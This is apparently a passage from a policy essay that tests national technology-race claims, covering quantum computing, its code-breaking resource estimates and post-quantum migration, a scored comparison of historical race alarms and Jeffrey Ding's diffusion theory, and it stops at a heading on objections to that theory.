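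*US ex-official's 6G spectrum alert reveals Washington's 'strategic anxiety'* (Ma and Chi, 2026), published in a Chinese state newspaper, repeats a claim by Paul Rosenzweig, a former US homeland security official, that China has nearly four times as much mid-band spectrum as the United States. Rosenzweig had tied the gap to leadership in AI on mobile devices. Mid-band spectrum is a better measure than the number of base stations because it limits how much data a network can carry, but it is more useful to know whether American networks are running short of it. A 2023 BCG article, produced with the trade association that was asking for more spectrum, cited a forecast of a serious shortage by 2027 if the government released no more.

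## Quantum computing, 2016 to today

A quantum computer uses the behaviour of atoms, photons or tiny electrical circuits to do certain calculations that an ordinary computer could not finish in any useful time. The calculation that worries governments most would break the encryption that protects bank transfers, software updates and much military traffic. *Before Q-Day* (Kop and Federici, 2026) gives the American goal as "Quantum First", before China. Nobody has built a machine that can break this encryption, so the main claim is still unresolved. But since 2016 governments and companies have also made claims about spending, speed and commercial uses, and several of those can now be checked.

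### How a quantum computer could break a code

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can be in a blend of both, and a full description of *n* qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, or about 9 quadrillion for 53 qubits. Measuring the qubits yields only one result, so the machine can't simply try every answer at once and pick the best. A quantum algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel each other, as overlapping waves do, so that the measurement probably gives the right one. Mathematicians know how to do this for only some problems.

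The RSA encryption system relies on the difficulty of factoring. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from a product 2,048 bits long. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method, which works by finding the period of a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, the method can start with another number, such as 7. When successive powers of 7 are divided by 15, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is four. Half the period is two, and 7² leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. With larger numbers, the neighbours usually only share a factor with the product, but an ordinary computer can extract it quickly.

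For a 2,048-bit product, the period is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can hold all the powers in one blend of states and use interference to find the period. A variant of Shor's algorithm breaks elliptic-curve encryption, which has shorter keys and secures many web connections and most cryptocurrencies. Shor's algorithm does not threaten the other main kind of encryption, in which both ends already share a secret key.

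Errors are the main obstacle. Good machines today get roughly one operation in a thousand wrong. At that rate, a run of 1,000 operations finishes without a mistake 37 per cent of the time, and a run of 10,000 about once in 22,000 attempts. Breaking RSA takes billions of operations. Engineers therefore spread the information in one *logical qubit* over many hardware qubits, called *physical qubits*, and keep checking them for errors. In the most common scheme, the surface code, the physical qubits form a square patch. Doubling the patch's width takes four times as many qubits, but the error rate falls exponentially as the patch widens, provided the hardware is already good enough. *Resource Estimation via Efficient Compilation of Key Quantum Primitives* (2026) gives a deliberately simplified example for RSA-2048 that uses 4,096 logical qubits, each made of 729 physical qubits (a patch 27 qubits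 wide), or about 3 million physical qubits in all.

### Money and qubits

People first counted government money. The European Commission announced a €1 billion programme in 2016, and a 2018 American law authorised about $1.2 billion over five years. The figures people usually quote for China are much larger. In 2017 newspapers reported that a planned national quantum laboratory in Hefei would cost about $10 billion, and the consultancy McKinsey later estimated China's total public funding at about $15 billion. No published Chinese budget confirms either figure, and both include quantum communication as well as computers.

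Comparing $15 billion with $1.2 billion is therefore misleading. The American law covered only civilian research, not military or company spending. IBM alone committed more than $10 billion to quantum computing in June 2026, according to Kop and Federici. Even an accurate total would measure each side's effort and be a poor guide to who was closer to a working machine.

The next measure of progress was the number of qubits. *Quantum Advantage* (Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026) lists successive IBM chips with 127 qubits (Eagle), 433 (Osprey) and 1,121 (Condor). It also lists a machine with more than 5,000 qubits from the Canadian company D-Wave, but that machine is an annealer, built to search for low-energy arrangements, and cannot run Shor's algorithm. After Condor, IBM turned to smaller chips with fewer errors. Helios, made by the American-British company Quantinuum, has 98 physical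 qubits, less than a tenth as many as Condor, and has run 48 logical qubits. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports the view that the number of physical qubits alone no longer measures progress, and that progress depends on combining them with error correction, connections and speed in a system that can grow.

### "Quantum supremacy"

In October 2019 Google announced that it had achieved "quantum supremacy", the physicist John Preskill's 2012 term for the point at which quantum computers can do things that ordinary computers cannot. *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor* (Martinis and Boixo, 2019) describes the test. Google's Sycamore chip ran a random sequence of operations on 53 qubits and then read out a string of 53 bits. Interference makes some strings more likely than others, and the task is to produce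 strings in roughly the right proportions. Sycamore produced a million of them in 200 seconds, and the Google team calculated that the world's fastest supercomputer would need 10,000 years to do the same.

| Year | Source | Time on an ordinary computer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Google | 10,000 years | Estimate |
| 2019 | IBM | 2.5 days | Estimate |
| 2021 | *Solving the Sampling Problem* | About 15 hours on 512 graphics processors | Actual run |
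| 2024 | *Leapfrogging Sycamore* | 86.4 seconds on 1,432 graphics processors | Actual run, with three times as many strings |

IBM's reply, *On “quantum supremacy”*, pointed out that Google had not made full use of disk storage. Storing nine quadrillion numbers at 8 bytes each takes 72 petabytes, which would not fit in a supercomputer's working memory but would fit on its hard disks. IBM had an interest in the answer, since it had built its own 53-qubit processor, and it did not run the simulation. But it called its 2.5-day estimate conservative and correctly predicted that the figure would fall. *Classical Simulation of Quantum Supremacy Circuits* (2020) noted that the 10,000-year figure came from the Google team's best estimate of what ordinary computers could do.

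The actual simulations came later. *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits* (2021) reported one that produced a million independent strings, and *Leapfrogging Sycamore* (2024) reported one that ran seven times faster than the quantum chip. Noise in Sycamore made both easier. Only about 0.2 per cent of its output carried the right pattern, so the simulations had to reproduce only that faint signal. The 2024 simulation used 13.7 kilowatt-hours, while cooling Sycamore used 4.3.

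Brooks Foxen, a graduate student on Google's team, told Signal Integrity Journal in 2019 that the 10,000-year estimate would probably come down. Foxen said a lead of 1.5 billion times left plenty of room, but that lead lasted less than five years.

The weaker claim, that quantum computers would outperform ordinary ones at this task, has held up better. In 2021 a group at the University of Science and Technology of China ran the same kind of test on 56 qubits of its Zuchongzhi chip. *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021) estimated that this was 100 to 1,000 times harder to simulate than Google's run. According to *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024), nobody had refuted the larger experiments by the end of 2024. Google's Willow chip and the latest Zuchongzhi both have 105 qubits, so China is a real competitor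 here. The task, running a random circuit, has no known practical value, though.

Claims about more useful tasks have met the same kind of challenge. In 2023 IBM used its 127-qubit Eagle chip to simulate a simple model of a magnet. Other researchers then reproduced the results on ordinary computers using tensor networks, which compress the description of a quantum state by keeping only the strongest links between its parts. Kshetrimayum and colleagues reviewed these disputes and concluded that a claim of advantage is only as good as the best ordinary method it was tested against, and that the best method is often unknown. They work for Multiverse Computing, which sells software based on tensor networks, but the published simulations support their conclusion.

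### Uses promised for small machines

*A blueprint for demonstrating quantum supremacy with superconducting qubits* (2017), published by the same Google group two years before the supremacy experiment, claimed that "merely 50 to 100 qubits could revolutionize scientific research". In March 2017 other Google researchers argued in *Nature* that companies could commercialise quantum technologies within five years. By 2019 Martinis and Boixo were working on near-term uses in physics, chemistry and machine learning. They also described what they called the first widely useful quantum algorithm for computer science, which generates random numbers that can be proven to come from a quantum computer. They planned a prototype within months.

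The five years ended in 2022, and machines with 50 to 100 qubits have existed since 2019. Scientists have learned from them, mostly about quantum physics and quantum computers, but the machines have not revolutionised research, and no company has found a commercial calculation that they do better than ordinary computers. The random numbers also took longer than planned. A team from the bank JPMorganChase and Quantinuum demonstrated them in 2025 on a Quantinuum machine.

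An experiment by the same two companies shows how far business uses had come by November 2026. According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026*, they ran a method for optimisation problems on 12 error-corrected logical qubits, using 97 physical qubits, but did not establish that the whole computation was protected against errors. A laptop can easily handle the 4,096 numbers needed to describe 12 qubits, so this was an engineering test. IBM had planned to show an advantage in scientific applications by 2026. In *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry*, Vellante (2026) sees the next contest as turning such results into something companies can use.

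Martinis and Boixo hoped that quantum computers would help design lighter batteries and better catalysts for making fertiliser, but they said this would require a fully error-corrected machine, which would take years of work to build. They gave no date, so nobody can yet say they were wrong.

### The shrinking code-breaker

While the commercial forecasts were failing, researchers kept reducing the estimated resources needed to break encryption with a quantum computer, though no machine capable of doing so existed. Two estimates give the clearest comparison because they assume the same hardware, a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each linked to its neighbours, with one error per thousand operations. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) put the requirement at 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy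 qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut it to under 1 million, but with a run of up to a week.

Most of the saving came from three changes. First, Gidney used approximate arithmetic, an idea from other researchers that needs far fewer logical qubits. The original version needed about 2 trillion *Toffoli gates*, the three-qubit operations that take up most of the running time, and he cut that to 6.5 billion. Second, he packed idle logical qubits more tightly, using 430 physical qubits for each instead of 1,352. Third, he shrank the areas that prepare the special states Toffoli gates consume. In the final design, 1,280 idle logical qubits take about 550,000 physical qubits, 131 active ones take 177,000 and the computing area takes 170,000, for a total of roughly 900,000. He rounded this up to a million to leave some slack.

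Elliptic-curve keys turned out to be an easier target. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) traces the decline in the estimated number of logical qubits needed to break one, starting from about 2,330 in 2017. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, March 2026) estimates that it would take 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits, or fewer than 500,000 physical ones. The attack would take 18 to 23 minutes, but half of the computation does not depend on the key. An attacker could do that half in advance and finish in 9 to 12 minutes once a key appeared. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a block of transactions, so a thief might be able to redirect a payment before it was final.

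Babbush and colleagues kept their circuits secret to avoid helping attackers, but published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist and are as small as claimed. The secrecy did not hold others back for long. The November 2026 paper *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* cites circuits from the company Initio Intelligence that need 1,380 to 2,022 logical qubits and 25 to 28 million Toffoli gates, compared with 70 to 90 million gates in Babbush and colleagues' version.

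| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid |
| Webber and colleagues, 2022 (in *Quantum Horizon*) | Elliptic curve, 256-bit | 317 million | 1 hour | Surface code |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Superconducting grid |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256-bit | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | Superconducting grid |
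| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256-bit | 29,588 | About 1 hour | Cat qubits |

The estimates in the last two rows are much lower because they assume different hardware that is harder to build. They come from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* by Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Alice & Bob, a French company that builds these qubits. Qubits suffer two kinds of error: a bit flip swaps 0 and 1, and a phase flip disturbs the relation between them. A cat qubit suppresses bit flips by design, so the machine mostly has to correct phase flips, which takes far fewer qubits. But the headline figure assumes that a typical qubit goes about 100 years without a bit flip, far longer than anyone has yet measured. If a typical qubit goes only an hour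 without one, the estimate doubles to about 45,000 qubits.

Another route uses single atoms that lasers hold and move so that any two can interact. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives estimates of 19,000 to 26,000 qubits to break elliptic-curve keys and 67,000 to 102,000 to break RSA-2048, depending on how much of the work runs in parallel. But Babbush and colleagues put the basic operations of atoms at 100 to 1,000 times slower than those of superconducting circuits. At that speed, a computer would be able to attack old, exposed keys but probably not payments in progress.

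Even on the familiar grid, Gidney's estimate of a million qubits assumes that none are defective, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*. Gidney saw no way to reach 100,000 without changing the hardware, so the most trustworthy part of the decline is the twentyfold fall from 2019 to 2025. Over roughly the same period, the largest superconducting chips grew about twentyfold, from 53 qubits to 1,121. The RSA estimate therefore went from nearly 400,000 times the size of Google's chip in 2019 to about 900 times the size of IBM's in 2025.

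People who warned that the threat to encryption would approach faster than hardware progress alone suggested have been right so far. Predictions of a code-breaking quantum computer by the mid-2020s were wrong, and it is too early to judge forecasts for the 2030s.

### Logical qubits and target dates

The number of logical qubits matters most for code-breaking, and the quantum computers of 2026 still have few. *Quantum Horizon* counts 48 on Helios and up to 96 in a system built by Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra, compared with the 1,200 that an attack on elliptic-curve keys would need.

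Even these numbers overstate what the machines can do, because logical qubits differ in quality. Helios makes 48 logical qubits from 98 physical ones, about two each, while Gidney's active logical qubits use 1,352 each to cut errors to one in a quadrillion per checking cycle. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Helios reached a record failure rate of 0.0005 per cent in November 2026. If every gate in Gidney's calculation failed that often, there would be more than 30,000 errors. Companies also disagree about what counts as a logical qubit. Microsoft and the start-up Qolab have proposed four conditions for a scalable one, and *Scalable Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) compares these with the rules of a $215 million contest run by the US Department of Energy.

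Most large companies now publish target dates. IBM's road map of June 2025 set out a machine with 200 logical qubits for 2029 and one with 2,000, able to run a billion operations, for 2033 or later. The first would be too small to break an elliptic-curve key. The second would have enough logical qubits and operations to do so, according to the 2026 estimates, but probably not enough operations to break RSA-2048. IBM has an interest in showing customers steady progress, but the target dates let others check whether it delivers.

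Kop and Federici are optimistic, at least about when quantum computers will arrive. They see vague road maps gaining dates and treat the falling estimates as a sign that the wait is getting shorter. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, took the opposite view in January 2025, telling analysts that very useful quantum computers were 15 to 30 years away. He backed away from that forecast that March. Quantum computers would have to outperform Nvidia's processors, so he had some reason to play down the technology, but his original forecast can be proved wrong before 2040 only if someone builds a very useful quantum computer by then.

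The mathematician Gil Kalai makes a more fundamental objection: errors in different qubits will be linked in ways that defeat error correction, so large machines will never work. The best evidence against him comes from Google's Willow chip. In 2024 its makers found that the error rate of a logical qubit fell by about half each time they enlarged the patch holding it. Error correction should produce this result, which would not have occurred if Kalai were right about small patches. It is not yet known whether the trend will continue across a thousand logical qubits working together.

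### Encryption that works whoever wins

A country can defend itself against quantum computers without building one, by switching to quantum-resistant encryption, also called post-quantum cryptography. This encryption runs on ordinary computers and relies on mathematical problems that no known quantum algorithm solves quickly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised its first standards for it in 2024. Once a bank or ministry has switched, a foreign code-breaking machine cannot read its new messages, whether that machine is built in 2030 or 2045. Unlike the Americans who worried about Soviet missiles, governments can therefore protect new messages without knowing how far a rival has got. A government that built the first such machine but kept its old encryption would still be exposed if a rival built another.

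Switching cannot protect messages that a rival has already recorded and stored to read later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is that if the years a secret must be kept plus the years migration will take exceed the years until the machine arrives, it is already too late for some secrets. If a ministry's files must stay secret for ten years, its migration takes eight, and the machine arrives in 2040, the ministry should have started by 2022. Kop and Federici say that past migrations of this kind took a decade or more.

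Digital signatures are less urgent in this sense, since a forger needs the machine at the time of the forgery. But Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoin locked in an old format that exposes the public key, so whoever has the first machine could take them. Many of these coins belong to people who have lost access and cannot move them.

The new methods might also fail. In 2022 researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a candidate that had reached the late stages of NIST's selection, in about an hour. Pappalardo and colleagues therefore recommend hybrid schemes during the transition. These combine an old method with a new one, so an attacker has to break both.

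The official timetable is slower than the companies'. A NIST draft from 2024 would discourage RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. Gidney did not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supported those dates because, he wrote, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." An executive order of 22 June 2026 set deadlines for federal systems, but it does not bind banks, utilities or hospitals, many of which use the same encryption.

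| Organisation | Step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates | Offer quantum-resistant certificates | From early February 2027 |
| Google's Chrome browser | Stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on a common elliptic curve, P-256 | 15 March 2027 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Move their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic | Complete its migration | 2027, brought forward from 2029 |
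| Google | Move its products | 2029 |

The Google date comes from Kop and Federici, and the others come from BagheeraAltered's *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (2026). Migration has gone furthest in protecting web traffic from eavesdroppers. Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that most of the human web traffic it handled already used a quantum-resistant method to agree on keys. Browsers and large hosting companies could make that change by updating their software. Migration has barely started for certificates and signatures, which prove that a website or software update is genuine, because every device that checks them has to change too.

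The sudden hurry in that table followed warnings about AI and had little to do with qubits. On 2 December 2026 three US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the National Security Agency also told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant methods. The next day, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the same call from American, British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had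 cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers, working separately, had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms while testing unreleased models. According to Alspach (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*, the companies said the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards. They have not said which algorithms are weak, what an attack would cost or whether it would need a quantum computer. If an ordinary computer is enough, AI has opened a way to break encryption without quantum computing, which "Quantum First" did not consider.

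## Which features of a race claim went with error

Several of the failed race claims went wrong in similar ways. The backers of the supersonic airliner and of the Fifth Generation computer both measured progress by a speed that few customers would pay for, and overlooked a cheaper technology that people bought instead. Such similarities are easy to find in hindsight. They help in judging new claims only if people could have recognized them at the time and if the race claims that proved correct did not share them.

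### Seven features, eight claims

Two readers should be able to score the same documents alike without knowing how the race ended, which calls for narrow definitions.

1. *Feat measured.* The quantity that the authors used to say who was ahead could rise while nobody bought or used the product.
2. *Paid forecaster.* Someone who estimated the prize would get money, contracts or a larger budget if the government acted on the claim. For weapons, the prize is safety from the rival's force, so the estimate that counts is the one of that force.
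3. *Borrowed success.* The authors argued from an earlier success with a different product.
4. *Missing rival path.* They did not compare the product with another technology, already known, that could give buyers the same benefit.
5. *Missing objectors.* Someone had warned in writing of harm to people who would not use the product, and the estimate of the prize made no deduction for it.
6. *Unheeded dissent.* Someone with much the same evidence disputed one of the claim's five assertions in writing before governments had committed most of the money, and the plan went ahead anyway.
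7. *Rival's word.* The main evidence of the rival's goal, budget or timetable was its own announcement.

The marks below are based on the documents that raised each alarm, such as the Gaither Report for the missile gap and Steven Chu's 2010 speech for clean energy. Where a claim appeared in several documents, a feature is marked "yes" if at least one of them shows it.

| Claim | Outcome | Feat measured | Paid forecaster | Borrowed success | Missing rival path | Missing objectors | Unheeded dissent | Rival's word |
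|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb, 1939 | False | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Missile gap, 1957 | False | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Supersonic airliners, 1962–63 | False | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fifth Generation, 1983 | False | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5G, 2017–19 | False so far | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
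| Memory chips, 1987 | Sound on memory | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Clean energy, 2010 | Sound | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Quantum computing, 2017 | Open | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| *False alarms with the feature* | | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| *Sound alarms with the feature* | | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

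An alarm counts as sound if the rival was winning the market the speaker named. The 5G alarm counts as false so far because most of the promised jobs and output have not appeared, although Huawei was a real competitor. A "no" under dissent is the least certain mark, because finding a dissent is easier than proving that nobody wrote one.

### Working through the supersonic row

The row for supersonic airliners needs the most judgement. Its claim appears in Najeeb Halaby's 1962 memorandum and in the programme Kennedy put to Congress in 1963. The measure, top speed, counts as a feat because it could rise without a single sale. Officials also quoted airline orders, which are closer to use, but a reader who used orders as the measure would have to decide whether a deposit of about 1 per cent of the price counts as buying.

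Halaby counts as a paid forecaster because he ran the agency that would manage the programme. The third mark is "no" because he argued from American manufacturers' existing lead, not from an earlier success with another product. The obvious precedent, the Comet, would have weakened his case for speed. He warned about Concorde but left out large subsonic jets, which bidders for the contract already had to treat as competitors.

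The fifth mark depends most on the wording. Kennedy named the sonic boom as a danger and set limits on it, so the mark would be "no" under a looser definition that counted only failure to mention the harm. The mark is "yes" because the FAA went on basing many of its market forecasts on supersonic flights over land, with no deduction for objections to the boom.

The Stanford Research Institute supplied the written dissent. Washington relied heavily on British and French forecasts for the rival's schedule and sales. The case therefore has six of the seven features.

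### Which features separate false alarms from sound ones

Financial interest does not separate true race claims from false ones. Forecasters with a financial interest appear in every settled case except the German bomb, and the bomb alarm was false. Dismissing every warning from an interested party would have meant dismissing the chipmakers, who correctly warned that they were losing their market. Dissent is nearly as common, and it can be wrong. In 1979 the US trade commission expected American chipmakers to keep their lead, disagreeing with an alarm that came true.

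Overlooking a rival technology is more closely associated with error. This omission appears in all three false alarms about civilian products and in neither sound alarm. That makes sense, because buyers want a cheap seat across the Atlantic or a computer that runs their programs, and they take whichever technology supplies it. No other technology replaced memory chips in the 1980s. Chu compared the batteries he hoped for with lithium-ion ones, and although lithium-ion won, he had named the right competitor.

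Among the settled cases, the claims that relied on the rival's own announcements were also all false alarms, but there were only two. Objectors were missing in one case, which is too few to learn from.

The two weapons cases do not fit this pattern. The fear of a German bomb has none of the seven features, and the missile gap has only two. Those claims were wrong because the rival was not racing, and readers could not have discovered that from the way the claims were argued. It took photographs and a mission into Germany to find out. The features therefore help in judging whether the prize is real and who will get it, but they help very little in judging what a hidden rival is doing.

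Another difference is clear only in hindsight. In both cases where the alarm was justified, customers had already moved to the rival. Japanese companies held most of the memory chip market by 1987, and China made 40 per cent of the world's solar equipment by 2010. Concorde, by contrast, had only options that airlines could drop, and Japan's Fifth Generation had only a plan and 40 researchers. 5G partly fits this pattern, since Huawei was selling equipment in dozens of countries and the warnings about its sales were the ones that held up. Even the justified alarms were reliable only about what customers had already done, and the Pentagon advisers' forecast for the rest of the chip industry was wrong.

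These patterns rest on only seven claims with settled outcomes, five false alarms and two sound. Three of the seven lack a rival path. If three claims were picked from the seven at random, all three would be false alarms 2 times in 7. Even a feature present in all five false alarms and in neither sound claim would arise by chance 1 time in 21, and the table covers seven features, which makes a chance match more likely.

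The scoring is subject to hindsight, like the memories it is meant to correct. Whoever fills in the fourth column knows that the Boeing 747 beat Concorde. A reader in 2010 might have marked clean energy "yes" as well, because shale drilling was making natural gas cheap and gas could also supply electricity. Nobody picks that example now, since solar power succeeded. A better test would have people score old documents with the names and dates removed, and would include forgotten claims.

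### How often technology forecasts come true

Researchers avoid part of this problem by scoring every checkable forecast in a set of documents instead of only the famous ones. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel of technologists and futurists rate the list. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. It rated about 80 per cent of those in computers and communication correct, but no more than 50 per cent in any of the other eight fields, including aerospace, defence and biotechnology.

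Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of each forecast. Only two made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts from numerical methods were more accurate than those from opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters predicted events too late as often as too early. The famous races give a different impression because their best-known mistakes were promises with dates that were too early.

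In that study a forecast succeeded if the event came early or late by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. Between 38 and 39 per cent of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's 1983 forecast for the mid-1990s looked roughly 12 years ahead, so it would have had a margin of about three and a half years either way.

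Those percentages come from Kott and Perconti (2018), *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, whose own figure was far higher. They collected 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020, made in the 1990s by five authors, one of them a novelist. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army rated the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and their 637 ratings averaged 0.76. Forecasts about handling information, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

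The difference between 14 and 76 per cent comes at least partly from the definition of success. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any country had built the system and had either qualified it through tests, put it on sale, or used it, even experimentally. Concorde would easily pass that test, and the Fifth Generation's parallel machine arguably would too. Kott and Perconti chose the test because they thought that judging a forecast by adoption "unduly conflates technology maturity with market and competitive conditions". That is reasonable for a laboratory deciding what to research, but a race claim is mostly about those conditions.

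Both authors held senior posts at the Army Research Laboratory, which plans research decades ahead, so they had some interest in finding long-range forecasts useful. They acknowledged that the study's main gap was its failure to count technologies that nobody had forecast, and they called such misses just as serious as false predictions. A race claim that leaves out a rival path makes this kind of miss.

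The better record of computing forecasts seems at odds with the Fifth Generation and with the uses promised for small quantum computers. Albright, quoted by Kott and Perconti, suggested that computing forecasts did better because computers were already becoming steadily more powerful and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. The Fifth Generation's engineers met their target for speed, which had a trend behind it, but they had no trend to extend for common sense.

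Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, led a larger study for the Pentagon in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them. Most methods did better than random guessing. But the team could not build a model that used nine attributes of each forecast to predict which would be accurate, and concluded that accuracy depended on chance or on something it had not recorded. The table here, with seven features of only eight race claims, is certainly not enough to build such a model. However, the study did not test the features in the table. Its nine attributes included method, field, country and type of publication, but not who would be paid or which alternatives the forecaster had considered.

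### Why the promises are nearly always large

Large promises help people get money, which would explain why forecasters with something to gain have raised both sound and false alarms. Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, measured this effect in 13,520 grant applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. They counted how often the applications used 139 promotional words, including "unique" and "revolutionary", from a list compiled by earlier researchers, and compared the successful applications with the unsuccessful ones.

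In a typical proposal, about one word in a hundred was promotional. After allowing for the applicant's record, the field, the year and the style of writing, the predicted chance of funding rose from 11 per cent for proposals with the fewest promotional words to 21 per cent for those with the most. A smaller set of 3,210 applications to two American government funders gave a similar result.

Proposals with more promotional words also tended to combine earlier research in more unusual ways, which Peng and colleagues took as a sign of originality. But this measure of originality had no detectable link with winning funding. Reviewers seem to have responded more to the promotional language than to the originality. This is a correlation, and better applicants may write with more confidence. The applications were also for ordinary research grants, not for programmes competing with a rival country.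 If something similar happens with national programmes, the ones that win funding will have come with large promises whether or not they deserved the money.

Early promises about a technology tend to shrink later. Geels and Smit studied old predictions of how information technology would change traffic and transport. In *Failed technology futures* they argue that this shift from sweeping promises to sober assessments is a normal part of how technologies develop. If they are right, early exaggeration is weak evidence of whether a technology will turn out well, which agrees with the table.

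The same pressures affect which races people declare. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains why in ITIF's *General-Purpose Technologies and the Rise of Great Nations, With Jeffrey Ding* (2024), a podcast from a Washington think tank. A new industry has a few companies that would gain a great deal from government support, so they lobby for it. Spreading a technology through the whole economy benefits everyone a little, so few people lobby for that. The think tank's president, Robert Atkinson, gave the example of the 2022 law that paid for chip factories. An early version would also have greatly expanded a programme that helps smaller manufacturers adopt new methods, but the final law left out the expansion.

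### Ding's argument for diffusion

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) offers a broader reason why inventing first matters less than people expect. Ding argues that a country rises to lead the world economy during an industrial revolution through faster *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through an economy after its invention. The technologies that matter most for this are *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity, which people in many industries can use and keep improving. The standard explanation, *leading-sector theory*, is instead that a country rises by dominating a few new industries.

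| Question | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When does a technology change national power? | Soon after its invention | After about four decades |
| What must a country do? | Invent first and export the new product | Adopt the technology throughout its economy |
| Where does growth come from? | A few new industries | Nearly all industries |
| What should a government support? | Research and top experts | Broad engineering training, and links between universities and companies |

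His historical evidence begins with Britain, where ironmakers in the late 1700s developed Cort's puddling process, a cheap way of making wrought iron. Iron was a small part of British exports and brought no large monopoly profits. In a 2022 Stanford HAI interview, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race*, Ding dates its main effect on growth to about 1815, when manufacturers were starting to use iron machinery widely.

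Ding's best illustration is the United States. Between 1870 and 1914, Britain, France and Germany were stronger in science and built very sophisticated machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. But American manufacturers used machine tools in far more industries, to make products from interchangeable parts. Ding attributes this difference to training. Britain produced too few mechanical engineers, and Germany trained many but concentrated on theory. In the United States, the Morrill Act founded land-grant universities in every state, and many universities set up practical courses.

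In Japan's case, the expected change of leadership never came. American policymakers in the 1980s feared that Japan would become the leading economic power through industries such as semiconductors and consumer electronics (Wellisz, *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a 2024 review of the book). Japan did dominate several of those industries, but American companies used computers across more of the economy, helped by a larger supply of software engineers, and productivity grew quickly in the 1990s. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024) describes the book's chapter on Japan as especially effective, because leading-sector theory predicted a Japanese victory.

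The memory chip case fits Ding's account well, since the United States lost that industry but kept its economic lead. Clean energy fits less well. By dominating a few industries, China gained exports, jobs and some power over other countries' supplies, much as leading-sector theory would predict. Ding would probably reply that solar panels are not a general-purpose technology. In a podcast from the think tank ECIPE (2025), he excludes electric vehicles and quantum computing from that group because only some parts of the economy can use them.

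### Objections to the diffusion theory

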